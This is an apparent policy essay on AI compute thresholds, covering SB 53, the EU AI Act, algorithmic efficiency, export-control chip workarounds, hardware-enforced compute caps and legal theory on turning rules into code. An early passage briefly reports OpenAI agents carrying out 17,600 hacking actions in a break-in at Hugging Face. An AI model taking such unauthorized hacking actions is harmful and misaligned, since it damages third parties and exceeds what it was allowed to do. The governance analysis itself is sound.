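McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Some accounts say that California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, found the same, but the recommendations the Governor listed when announcing it do not include a new threshold.

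The public record doesn't show whether compute was the reason. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He may have meant the compute threshold or the amount of harm that the statute requires.

SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only if the model is above a compute threshold and the harm is serious enough. Below the threshold, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If OpenAI's agents ran on models below the threshold, the company would not have had to report the break-in even if people had died. If the models were above it, OpenAI still didn't have to report, because the break-in apparently did too little harm to count. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee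 cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions by two models, one of them unreleased, between 9 and 13 July. Without knowing the training compute of both models, an outsider can't tell whether the incident failed one condition or both.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore not have been enough to make OpenAI report the break-in. The EU already uses 10^25 and has a similar difficulty. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and suggests that this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the duty covers.

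### How better methods lower the compute a capability needs

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls threefold every year. If the capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / 3^t

The time it takes to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 is

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

After that, a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations does not cover a model with that capability even if the developer uses almost ten times as much compute as it needs.

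President Biden's order adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and California adopted the same threshold two years later. At the threefold rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take about 3.3 × 10^24 by December 2026, which is also below 10^25.

The result is sensitive to the assumed threefold rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains by experiment. They trained models on different combinations of published training methods and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12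 times as efficient over the period, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

| Basis for the rate | Gain per year | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han's small experiments | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| Doubling every nine months | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Assumption used here | 3-fold | 2.1 years |

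Patel and Han's runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and their rate may be too low for larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as runs grow. In the paper's hypothetical example, a technique saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Patel and Han's experiments also left out any discoveries the leading companies have kept secret.

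A fixed threshold can produce both errors at once. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold. At the threefold rate, a developer could match its performance by December 2026 with about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. The Act would presume that the older model posed systemic risk but would not presume this of the newer one, even though the two were equally capable.

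### Has progress come loose from compute?

More evidence comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

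This does not by itself show that compute has become a worse proxy. Loss can fall because a company found better methods or because it trained larger models, and a compute threshold would still capture the larger models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks both happened. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and made several larger runs in quick succession. gw offers this as the default explanation, without insisting that it is right. An outsider would need to know the compute used for each model, as well as its loss, to choose between the explanations.

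The flat part of OpenAI's curve is a bigger problem for thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from teaching models to reason. Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The two models had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

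The legal count includes reinforcement learning but weighs every operation equally, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one spent on pretraining. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes such later enhancements as using much less compute than pretraining. Companies have since made them larger, so the count should now reflect capability somewhat better.

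### A fixed danger or a moving frontier

Whether a threshold should go up or down over time depends on what the law is for. If the law is meant to catch every model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because training a model that dangerous takes less compute over time. If it is meant to watch the most advanced models, the threshold has to follow the compute used to train them. Between 2010 and May 2024 it would have had to rise, because the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year.

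The AI Act is aimed mostly at frontier models. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which fits Erben and colleagues' advice that the Commission raise the threshold to 10^26. But McCandlish's disclosure suggests that 10^26 is now too high even for a law meant to cover only frontier models.

The disclosure also weakens a good argument for accepting a threshold that misses some capable models. According to that argument, new capabilities usually appear first in the largest models and later in models trained with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that responsible work at the frontier can give society time to understand a capability and prepare defences before it spreads. Missing the later models would then matter less, because regulators would already have seen the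 capability in a larger one. But if some of the models that advanced the frontier were themselves below the threshold, regulators may have seen neither those models nor the later ones that matched them.

### The case for keeping a number

The same article still calls compute thresholds one of the best options available. Compute is easy to estimate in advance and to check, and a high threshold spares universities, individual researchers and most small companies, because frontier training is expensive. They would know they were exempt without asking a lawyer. The article recommends using the threshold as a "filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and updating it.

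Testing what a model can do would measure the danger more directly than compute does, but a developer can test a model thoroughly only once it exists. Forecasting a model's abilities is hard because some appear suddenly. GPT-3 models could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication jumped. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from tests that give no credit for near misses. That may not reassure a regulator much, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack poses a different problem from one that almost can.

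Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so it would not go out of date as a compute threshold does. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea but objects that loss does not cover reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's position, a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

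Comparing loss across companies would be difficult too, because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limits on loss as one measure among several, but warn that developers could game them. A limit on loss would also be hard to enforce on a chip. A chip can count operations as they happen, but measuring loss requires someone to choose a test text, keep it out of the training data and run the model on it.

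### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised that figure on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. The leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the recommended threshold, so in Sacks's view the rule would reach developers of much less capable systems. Those developers would find the costs harder to bear than their richer rivals would, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

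McCandlish's disclosure four days later partly resolves this. The largest models may take 10^27, but if some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26, a frontier model can be less than tenfold above 10^25, and models between 10^25 and 10^26 are not necessarily weak.

Sacks has a better point about small companies. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 implies about $7 million for 10^25 at the same prices. A start-up can afford that after one good funding round, and a full set of safety assessments might be a large expense compared with the training run.

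Legislators can deal with this by adding a second condition to the compute threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to define a large developer partly by revenue, with a minimum of $100 million, to avoid burdening start-ups. The final law raised that figure to $500 million. SB 27 would combine a threshold of 10^25 operations with one of $1 billion in research spending. Anthropic's recommendation is also limited to large developers, so Sacks's objection applies mainly to a version of the rule that Anthropic did not propose. A rich company that trains a modest model would still be covered, but it can afford to comply.

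Others think 10^25 is too high. Lifland and colleagues suspect that a newly trained model below 10^25 can already outperform the older, larger models that companies would have to use for their research during SB 27's waiting period. They judge the threshold as part of a way to slow AI research, which becomes less effective with each model the threshold misses. Sacks is concerned with the costs it creates, so no single figure is likely to satisfy both him and them.

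### How the law can correct a bad threshold

The AI Act assumes that its number will sometimes be wrong and provides three remedies.

A provider whose model is harmless but above the threshold must give well-substantiated arguments, based on the model's specific characteristics, to rebut the presumption. For example, the provider of a model trained by outdated methods with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might show that the model does far worse than current ones on every relevant test. The word "exceptionally" in Article 52 suggests that the Commission should not accept many such arguments, and nothing in the article suspends the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

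The Commission can individually designate a dangerous model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. It must consider the criteria listed in an annex, including the model's compute, number of parameters, data, kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a large effect on the European market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. From six months after designation, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

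If the number goes out of date, the Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so compute need not remain the only measure that triggers a presumption.

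The rebuttal is likely to work better than the designation. A provider whose model is covered by mistake knows this and has good reason to object. When a dangerous model falls below the threshold, its provider sends no notice, so the Commission has to learn about the model another way. A widely used model will eventually attract attention, but one that a company uses only internally might not.

SB 53 has no rebuttal or designation process, so California has to amend the statute to change which models it covers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an early version of SB 1047 would have let a new state agency set the compute threshold from 2027 for models costing more than $100 million to train. AB 1, which Mowshowitz says implements and sometimes goes beyond the state's November report, would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. If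 it passes in 2027 as an ordinary statute, it will take effect in January 2028. By then, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 will take about 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the new threshold too.

A legislature could write the decline into the law by dividing the threshold by three every January, and a chip could follow the same schedule just as easily. But if efficiency grew only 1.9-fold a year, the threshold would be about four times too low after three years and would catch many harmless models.

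### Chips built to fall under a limit

Manufacturers have designed hardware around the numerical limits in American export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, meaning those that exceeded both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

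Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It changed the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800, and both modified chips were lawful. In October 2023 the department dropped the test of link speed, so a high performance score alone required a licence, and added lower limits for some less powerful chips. Nvidia then designed the H20.

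| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet made | No, until April 2025 |

The H20 was just under a limit of 2,400. It was a mediocre chip for training, but its memory was faster than the standard H100's, which made it good at running finished models. The 2023 rule did not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, as did other chips that matched its memory speed or link speed. A few months later the government agreed to grant licences.

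Officials thus corrected the rule once by rewriting it after a year and once by a letter about a particular chip. Neither correction affected chips already delivered. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which the first version of the export rule had allowed. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, although V3 competed with the best American models of late 2024.

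Export controls are ordinary law, with no meter or off-switch in the chip. Their history is still relevant to technical caps, because a cap would also rely on a few measurable quantities chosen in advance, and manufacturers and their customers would have the same reasons to look for gaps in what the designers measured.

### What a chip in use can still change

Engineers can make some numbers adjustable. In the allowance design that Ansari describes, the licence issuer could reduce each new allowance from 10^22 operations to 10^21 on the day the law tightened. A chip that had just received a full allowance would keep running for at most 289 days at 40% of its peak speed, which is less time than California usually needs to amend a statute. If the law loosened, the issuer could raise the allowance at once.

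Limits fixed in the factory would be much harder to correct. Suppose a regulator restricts pods to 10,000 chips, each with an allowance of 10^22 operations, to cap runs at 10^26. To lower the cap to 10^25 without changing the allowance, it would need pods of 1,000 chips. It could not rewire the pods it had already approved, so it would have to wait for owners to replace them. Aarne and colleagues expected new chips to take about four years to become common. Over that time, a threefold annual gain compounds to 81-fold, so a capability that took 10^26 operations when the designers chose the pod size would take 1.2 × 10^24.

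Even an adjustable chip can only be given a new limit on something it already measures. The Commission can designate a model because it does well on tests or has many users, but a chip that counts operations records neither. A licence issuer could consider these facts when deciding whether to renew a licence, and could grant a larger allowance to a developer who showed that a project was harmless. The issuer's staff would then be making the kind of judgment the Commission makes under Article 52, and the chip would enforce their decision.

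FlexHEG's guarantee processor would be more adaptable because it could receive new rules as well as new numbers, but someone would still have to test the model to apply a rule about capability. The processor could perhaps confirm that a developer had run an approved test before continuing a training run, if the test existed when the run began.

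## Interpretation and exceptions: what is lost when a legal rule becomes code

FlexHEG's guarantee processor could receive new rules, but only after somebody had written them as a program. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether anyone can turn a legal rule into a program without changing it. Sceptics argue that legal words have clear cases and doubtful ones, and that deciding a doubtful case takes judgement about what the rule is for and what has happened. Because a program has to contain its answer before the case arises, they conclude that it enforces a different rule from the one the legislature passed.

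The difference matters only if the program and a court would reach different results for some actual training runs. How much it matters depends largely on how often such cases arise and how much harm a wrong result does.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. He argued that better drafting cannot remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that banned vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than children's pleasure in electric toy cars.

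Hart thought judges needed discretion only in doubtful cases. Lon Fuller of Harvard Law School replied in the same year that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. Suppose residents want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule was almost certainly not written with memorials in mind.

Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations, under which the police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off in his seat at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Read literally, the law covers the passenger but not the man with the pillow, and a device that detected sleep would make the same mistake every time.

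The number 10^26 is precise, but the words around it have open texture, as the disputes over what counts as one training run show. In the example project, the metered total was 1.39 times the total under California's rule. For a project with the same mix of work and a threshold of 10^26, lawyers would have something to argue about only if its metered total was between 10^26 and 1.39 × 10^26. Outside that range, both totals would fall on the same side of the threshold.

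Fuller's objection also applies outside that band. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations is over the threshold on either count, so more careful counting would not change the result. But if the finished model could only forecast storms, a legislature worried about catastrophic risk might not want to stop the run.

### What a program fixes in advance

James Grimmelmann's *Regulation by Software* (2005) describes how software differs from other kinds of regulation. Software applies its rules automatically and immediately, and it can apply more complicated rules than any official could. But people can't ignore it as they might ignore a sign, they often can't see which rule it is applying, and one fault can make the whole system fail at once.

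A later essay by Grimmelmann, *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, treats programmers and computers as interpreters, much like lawyers and judges. On this view, a programmer who writes a statute as a program interprets it once, and the computer then applies that interpretation to everyone.

Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, uses the term "technological management" for regulation that works through what Lessig called architecture. For example, a row of bollards keeps cars out of a park, but it also blocks an ambulance that needs to get in. Brownsword is concerned that under such regulation people can no longer choose to obey a rule because they think it is right. This is a serious concern about governing citizens, but it has less force for a handful of companies whose mistakes could harm everyone else.

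The objection that code makes law harder to contest is harder to dismiss. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that "code-driven law" freezes the future. People can propose another reading of a written law in court, and the law's meaning can develop through such arguments, but when a program applies a built-in reading, the argument can begin only after the program has acted. Laurence Diver has a related worry about "computational legalism", in which people must obey code exactly and have no time to think between the rule and the act.

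Badly designed systems can make even the later argument difficult. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes American welfare systems in which programmers had encoded the wrong rules, mostly by mistake or inattention. The systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation, and many kept no record that would show why. A signed log of what a chip counted and the limit it applied would give a developer more evidence than those welfare claimants had. But the log would record only the interpretation of the rule that the chip had applied, and the developer would still have to persuade somebody that another interpretation was correct.

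### Programmers given the same law

Lisa Shay, an engineer at the US Military Academy at West Point, and three colleagues tested how differently programmers can interpret a simple law. They chose speed limits, which seem to need no interpretation because a car is either over the limit or it isn't.

According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point who had two weeks for the task. They received speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and the speed limits on its route. Some were told to apply the letter of the law. Others worked from a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

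*Strict-ish liability?*, an Oxford commentary on the experiment from Practical Ethics, reports that 52 programmers worked separately on data from the same hour-long commute. Some of their programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The experimenters' own paper, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), puts the highest totals at over 500 tickets for the hour.

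The programmers had to settle points that the speed limit leaves open, such as whether a minute of continuous speeding was one offence or sixty, and whether to allow a margin, as most police officers do. The car sometimes went over the limit on hills even with the cruise control set exactly at it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the experimenters later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. One said she would if she could build in an exception for herself, and the rest said no.

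A compute rule can leave the same kind of gap. If a program checked a company's research share under SB 27 every hour and counted each reading over the cap as a separate violation, a daily fine of $1 million would become $24 million. The statute would have to define a violation before anyone could program the fine.

The results apply less to a regulator that takes its time, because the students had no legal training and nobody with authority over traffic law to answer their questions. Shay and colleagues recommended a detailed specification and rigorous testing, and any serious authority would insist on both before putting a cap into a chip. The results are mainly a reason not to hand a statute to a chip maker's engineers and leave them to interpret it on their own.

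Adding a lawyer to the team may not be enough. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn the same part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that advises people on whether bankruptcy would cancel their debts. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. The teams had up to five hours.

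The excerpt covered debts from fraud, child support and similar family obligations, and student loans. Bankruptcy does not cancel these debts, though a court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". That phrase is vague, and American courts use two different tests for it. But courts agree entirely on the rule's structure, which requires each debt to be considered separately, so bankruptcy can cancel one of a person's debts and leave another in place.

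Only two of the 15 programs got that structure right, one from each kind of team. The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. But the law students mostly left testing to their partners and trusted them when they said the program worked. Most of the programs made the law look stricter than it is, and none of the teams noticed its own errors.

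Six mixed teams are too few to show whether lawyers help, and the conditions were closer to a weekend programming contest than to a chip maker's design process. The kind of mistake is still instructive because it concerned a part of the law that no court disputes. Compute rules invite similar mistakes. For example, the European Commission has separate counting rules for its thresholds of 10^25 and 10^23, and a programmer who assumed that one count applied to both would get the law wrong even though none of the wording is vague.

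### Seven years to automate the strike zone

Professional baseball has spent far more time and money on such a test. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must decide whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above a plate on the ground. The rulebook defines the box precisely, but Major League Baseball still experimented for seven years, from 2019, before it adopted an automated system for the 2026 regular season.

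In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied how the league developed its automated strike zone. They interviewed seven league executives and 11 fans, attended games and umpire training camps, and reviewed documents. They found that the machine enforces a different zone from the one in the rulebook.

| | Rulebook | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batter's stance | 53.5% of the batter's standing height |
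| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batter's stance | 27% of standing height |
| Shape | A three-dimensional box over the plate | A flat plane at the middle of the plate |

The league tried to measure the batter's stance but couldn't do it reliably, so it based the strike zone on height instead. Over the years it tested upper limits between 51% and 56% of the batter's height, partly because it wanted fewer strikeouts and more action for the fans. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts but led to more walks.

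The league began with a three-dimensional strike zone, as the rulebook requires. The machine then called strikes on steeply dropping curveballs that only clipped the zone, which umpires almost never do. Players complained, and an executive recalled umpires warning that nobody would believe it if they called such a pitch a strike. The league replaced the three-dimensional zone with a plane and moved the plane back until the calls matched what players were used to.

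These choices affected the calls far more than camera accuracy did. For a batter six feet tall, raising the top of the strike zone from 51% to 56% of his height moves it by 3.6 inches, while league officials give the tracking system's median error as 0.17 inches. Compute rules have the same problem, because even a perfect measurement of compute would not settle disputes over definitions.

The league also limited how often the machine makes the call. Umpires call every pitch, and a team can challenge a call and have the machine review it until the team has lost two challenges. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred this system, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% wanted the machine to make every call. In one minor league that year, teams challenged about 1% of pitches.

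Wang and colleagues conclude that people should regard enforcement technology as the rule itself, rather than an approximation of it. That fits baseball, because the league writes the rulebook, runs the machine and can make the two match at any time. The conclusion is too strong for a statute. If a chip stopped a training run that the statute allowed, a court could rule that the chip should not have stopped it, and the developer would have a legal right to continue, though perhaps no immediate way to do so.

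The study ended before the first full season with the machine and included no interviews with current players or umpires. For compute rules, the most worrying part may be the seven years of testing. The league could test one version after another because it had thousands of pitches to learn from and a bad call did little harm. It also had generations of umpires' decisions to match. A regulator designing a compute cap would have only a handful of very large runs to learn from and no settled practice to copy.

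### The case against perfect enforcement

Several legal scholars have argued that it can be undesirable even for a program to apply a rule exactly as written. Michael Rich asked in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) whether governments should require devices that stop a car from starting when they detect alcohol on the driver's breath. Christina Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008) considered when to use such technology and when to limit it.

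Wang and colleagues summarise three main reasons for caution in this literature: breaking a law is sometimes how people get it changed, emergencies call for human judgement, and ordinary social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking. Hartzog and colleagues add that legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that enforcement would be expensive and officials lenient. A speed limit that seems reasonable when the police stop one speeding driver in a thousand may seem far too low when a machine fines every one.

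Hartzog thinks perfect prevention is worse than perfect enforcement, according to Robohub. A driver who speeds to hospital past an infallible camera gets a ticket and can contest it, but if the car cannot exceed the limit, the passenger gets to the hospital late.

Jonathan Zittrain raised a related concern in *The Future of the Internet* (2008). He feared that makers' ability to alter devices after selling them would make it easy to enforce a bad law or a mistaken judgment completely before anyone had time to reconsider it. With older technology, losing a patent case could stop a company from selling more machines, but the ones people already owned kept working. In 2006, however, a Texas court ordered the satellite television company EchoStar, which had lost a patent case, to disable the recording function in millions of boxes already in customers' homes. An appeals court put the order on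 hold.

Some of these arguments are weak when applied to training runs. Few people would defend a company's freedom to break a cap as a form of protest, and the economy doesn't depend on routine violations of a rule that applies to five companies. A legislature writing a new cap would also know that machines would enforce it and could set the number accordingly. If the cap exists to prevent a catastrophe, punishing the developer afterwards may be useless. The argument from emergencies is much stronger, because a legislature can't list them all in advance.

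### Copyright locks

Copyright law has dealt for more than 25 years with technical controls that can't apply legal exceptions. Film and music companies put digital locks on their products to prevent copying, but American law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the person took, and the effect on the market for the work. A lock might measure how much someone copies, but it can't detect whether thirty seconds of a film are for a lecturer's class or a pirate's website. A chip likewise can't detect why somebody is training a model.

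Congress made the problem worse in 1998 when it banned bypassing the locks and supplying tools for doing so. As a remedy, it also let the Librarian of Congress, every three years, exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing. Past exemptions have covered short film clips for teaching and criticism, reading software for blind people, and repairs to vehicles.

The exemptions have two weaknesses that matter for chips. First, people with a new legitimate use may have to wait up to three years for the next round. Second, an exemption makes it lawful to bypass the lock, but the manufacturer doesn't have to help, and the ban on supplying the tools still applies. Somebody without technical skill may therefore have a right but no practical way to use it. Hartzog asked as early as 2005 whether the exemptions protected fair use effectively.

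A legislature that built a compute cap into chips would presumably forbid tampering with them, and it would have better reason to do so than Congress had for protecting films. It could hardly then tell exempt developers to break the cap themselves. Any exemption would have to come with a working licence, so the official who granted it would need the power to issue licences or to order someone else to issue them.

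### The case for putting rules into code

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue that a coded rule can be flexible. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they predict that legislatures will set a general goal and machines will turn it into a specific instruction for each situation, which they call a microdirective. Microdirectives would combine the certainty of a rule with the flexibility of a standard. Instead of a fixed speed limit of 55 miles an hour, a driver might see a limit of 62 on a dry, empty road and 40 in fog.

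A compute cap could work the same way, with a higher limit for a developer with strong security and a lower one for a model that had done alarmingly well in biology tests. But adaptive rules need data on outcomes. Traffic engineers can learn how speed affects safety from millions of journeys and many accidents. There have been few training runs above 10^26 operations, and nobody wants to find the right limit by waiting for catastrophes. The legislature would also have to define its goal precisely enough for software to adjust the limit. For example, it might have to state how much risk of disaster it would accept in exchange for a medical advance, a trade-off that legislatures usually avoid putting into numbers.

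Others would code whatever law can be formalised, but no more. Wiles (2026) recommends this in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and regards tax software as the field's clearest success. Tax software mostly does arithmetic on numerical inputs. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code that is meant to follow the law clause by clause, so that a lawyer can compare each piece of the program with the text it came from. Some governments have gone further and experimented with "rules as code", in which officials draft the legal text and the program together and fix ambiguities before the law passes.

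A compute cap, like a tax, involves adding up numbers and comparing the total with a limit, and a cap of 10^26 needs much less interpretation than a duty to act reasonably. But Wiles observes that when tax software produces illegal results, the cause is usually how people sorted real events into accounting categories, and seldom the calculation. The same is likely for compute, where deciding whether an operation was training, testing or serving customers is much harder than the addition. Drafting the law and the program together would at least bring those questions to the legislature's attention while it could still answer them.

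Coded rules also have an advantage in equal treatment. Hartzog and colleagues argue for keeping people involved, but acknowledge that automation can reduce bias and abuse of discretion. An official who can make exceptions can make them for friends or for companies with effective lobbyists. Developers might trust a cap more if they knew it stopped their competitors at the same limit.

The claim that a program must fix its interpretation of a rule in advance is true of a counter in a chip, but less true of a language model, which can read a developer's application and weigh the circumstances. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents can already interpret contracts and write opinions like those of a judge, and expects their ability to enforce rules to both strengthen and undermine legal institutions.

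A language model could therefore handle some of the exceptions that a counter can't. But it might treat two similar applications differently, which would remove some of the certainty that made the numerical cap attractive. Using one would also put an AI system in charge of limits on AI development, and the models best suited to the task come from the companies that the limits are meant to restrain.

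### A vaccine run reaches the cap

Suppose chips enforce a cap of 10^26 operations, and researchers are training a model to design a vaccine against a deadly new virus. They planned to use 9 × 10^25 operations, but a fault forced them to repeat 1.5 × 10^25 of them. The chips stop at 10^26, with 5 × 10^24 operations left. The remaining work would take about 35 hours on 100,000 H100s.

If the cap existed only in a statute, the researchers could finish the run and defend themselves later. A prosecutor might decide not to bring a case. For many crimes, defendants can also plead necessity, which Hartzog and colleagues explain as breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm than the one the law was meant to prevent. But courts usually require that the danger was imminent and that there was no lawful alternative, so researchers who could have telephoned the authority and didn't would have a weak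 case.

The technical cap takes that choice away. Developers routinely save snapshots of a model during training, so the researchers would lose time but not the model. Waiting two days for the licence issuer to grant more operations would matter little in a project that still faced months of laboratory tests and clinical trials, but waiting two months could lead to many deaths.

Supporters of the cap can reasonably reply that a model that can design vaccines has learnt a great deal about viruses, and may be just the kind of model the legislature feared. With a purely legal cap, the researchers would decide for themselves whether their purpose justified the risk, under pressure and with a strong incentive to say yes. The technical cap forces them to get a second opinion first. An automatic exemption for vaccine research would remove that benefit, because the chip can't check what the training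 is for and any developer could claim the exemption.

The legislature could provide for this emergency in advance, for example by giving the health minister a signing key that adds 20% to a named project's allowance during a declared epidemic. The researchers need only 5% more, so they could finish. The program would carry out the exception reliably, but a person would still decide whether it applied.

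Hart's point about foresight limits this approach. Suppose a developer finds that a model already in wide use has a dangerous flaw, and that correcting it would take the model's total past 10^26 operations. The health minister's key would not help, because nobody foresaw this case. A general power to grant extra operations for good reason would cover it, but "good reason" is a standard that somebody would have to apply.

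### A court suspends the cap halfway through a run

In the second case, a developer challenges the cap in court while a run is under way on 100,000 H100s. After about two weeks, with the run at 5 × 10^25 operations, a judge suspends the cap until the court decides whether it is lawful.

If the cap is only a legal rule, the developer can choose to continue past 10^26 without anyone's help. It might hesitate, because American law leaves some doubt about whether a government can later punish what people did while a law was suspended.

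If the cap is built into the chips, the judge's order does not lift it by itself. The chips will still stop two weeks later, when their allowances run out, unless the licence issuer grants more. If the order only told officials to stop enforcing the cap, they might obey by shutting down the licensing system, and every chip that depended on renewals would then stop, including those that never train anything. The judge would have to order the issuer to keep granting licences, and many American courts demand a stronger case for ordering somebody to act than for ordering somebody to stop.

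The order might also suspend the cap for one developer but not for its competitors. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, American federal courts have generally had to limit such orders to what the plaintiffs need. If the developers all rented chips from the same cloud provider, the system would have to identify whose work each chip was doing before it could apply the right rule.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system that might cope better. Before each act by an AI agent, computers would check digital legal documents that apply the statutes and court decisions in force at that moment. A chip's licence could in principle work the same way. But somebody would still have to turn the judge's order into a form the computer could use, and an order limited to certain parties or models would need interpretation like any other legal text. Blycha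 and colleagues include testing the system in practice among their open questions.

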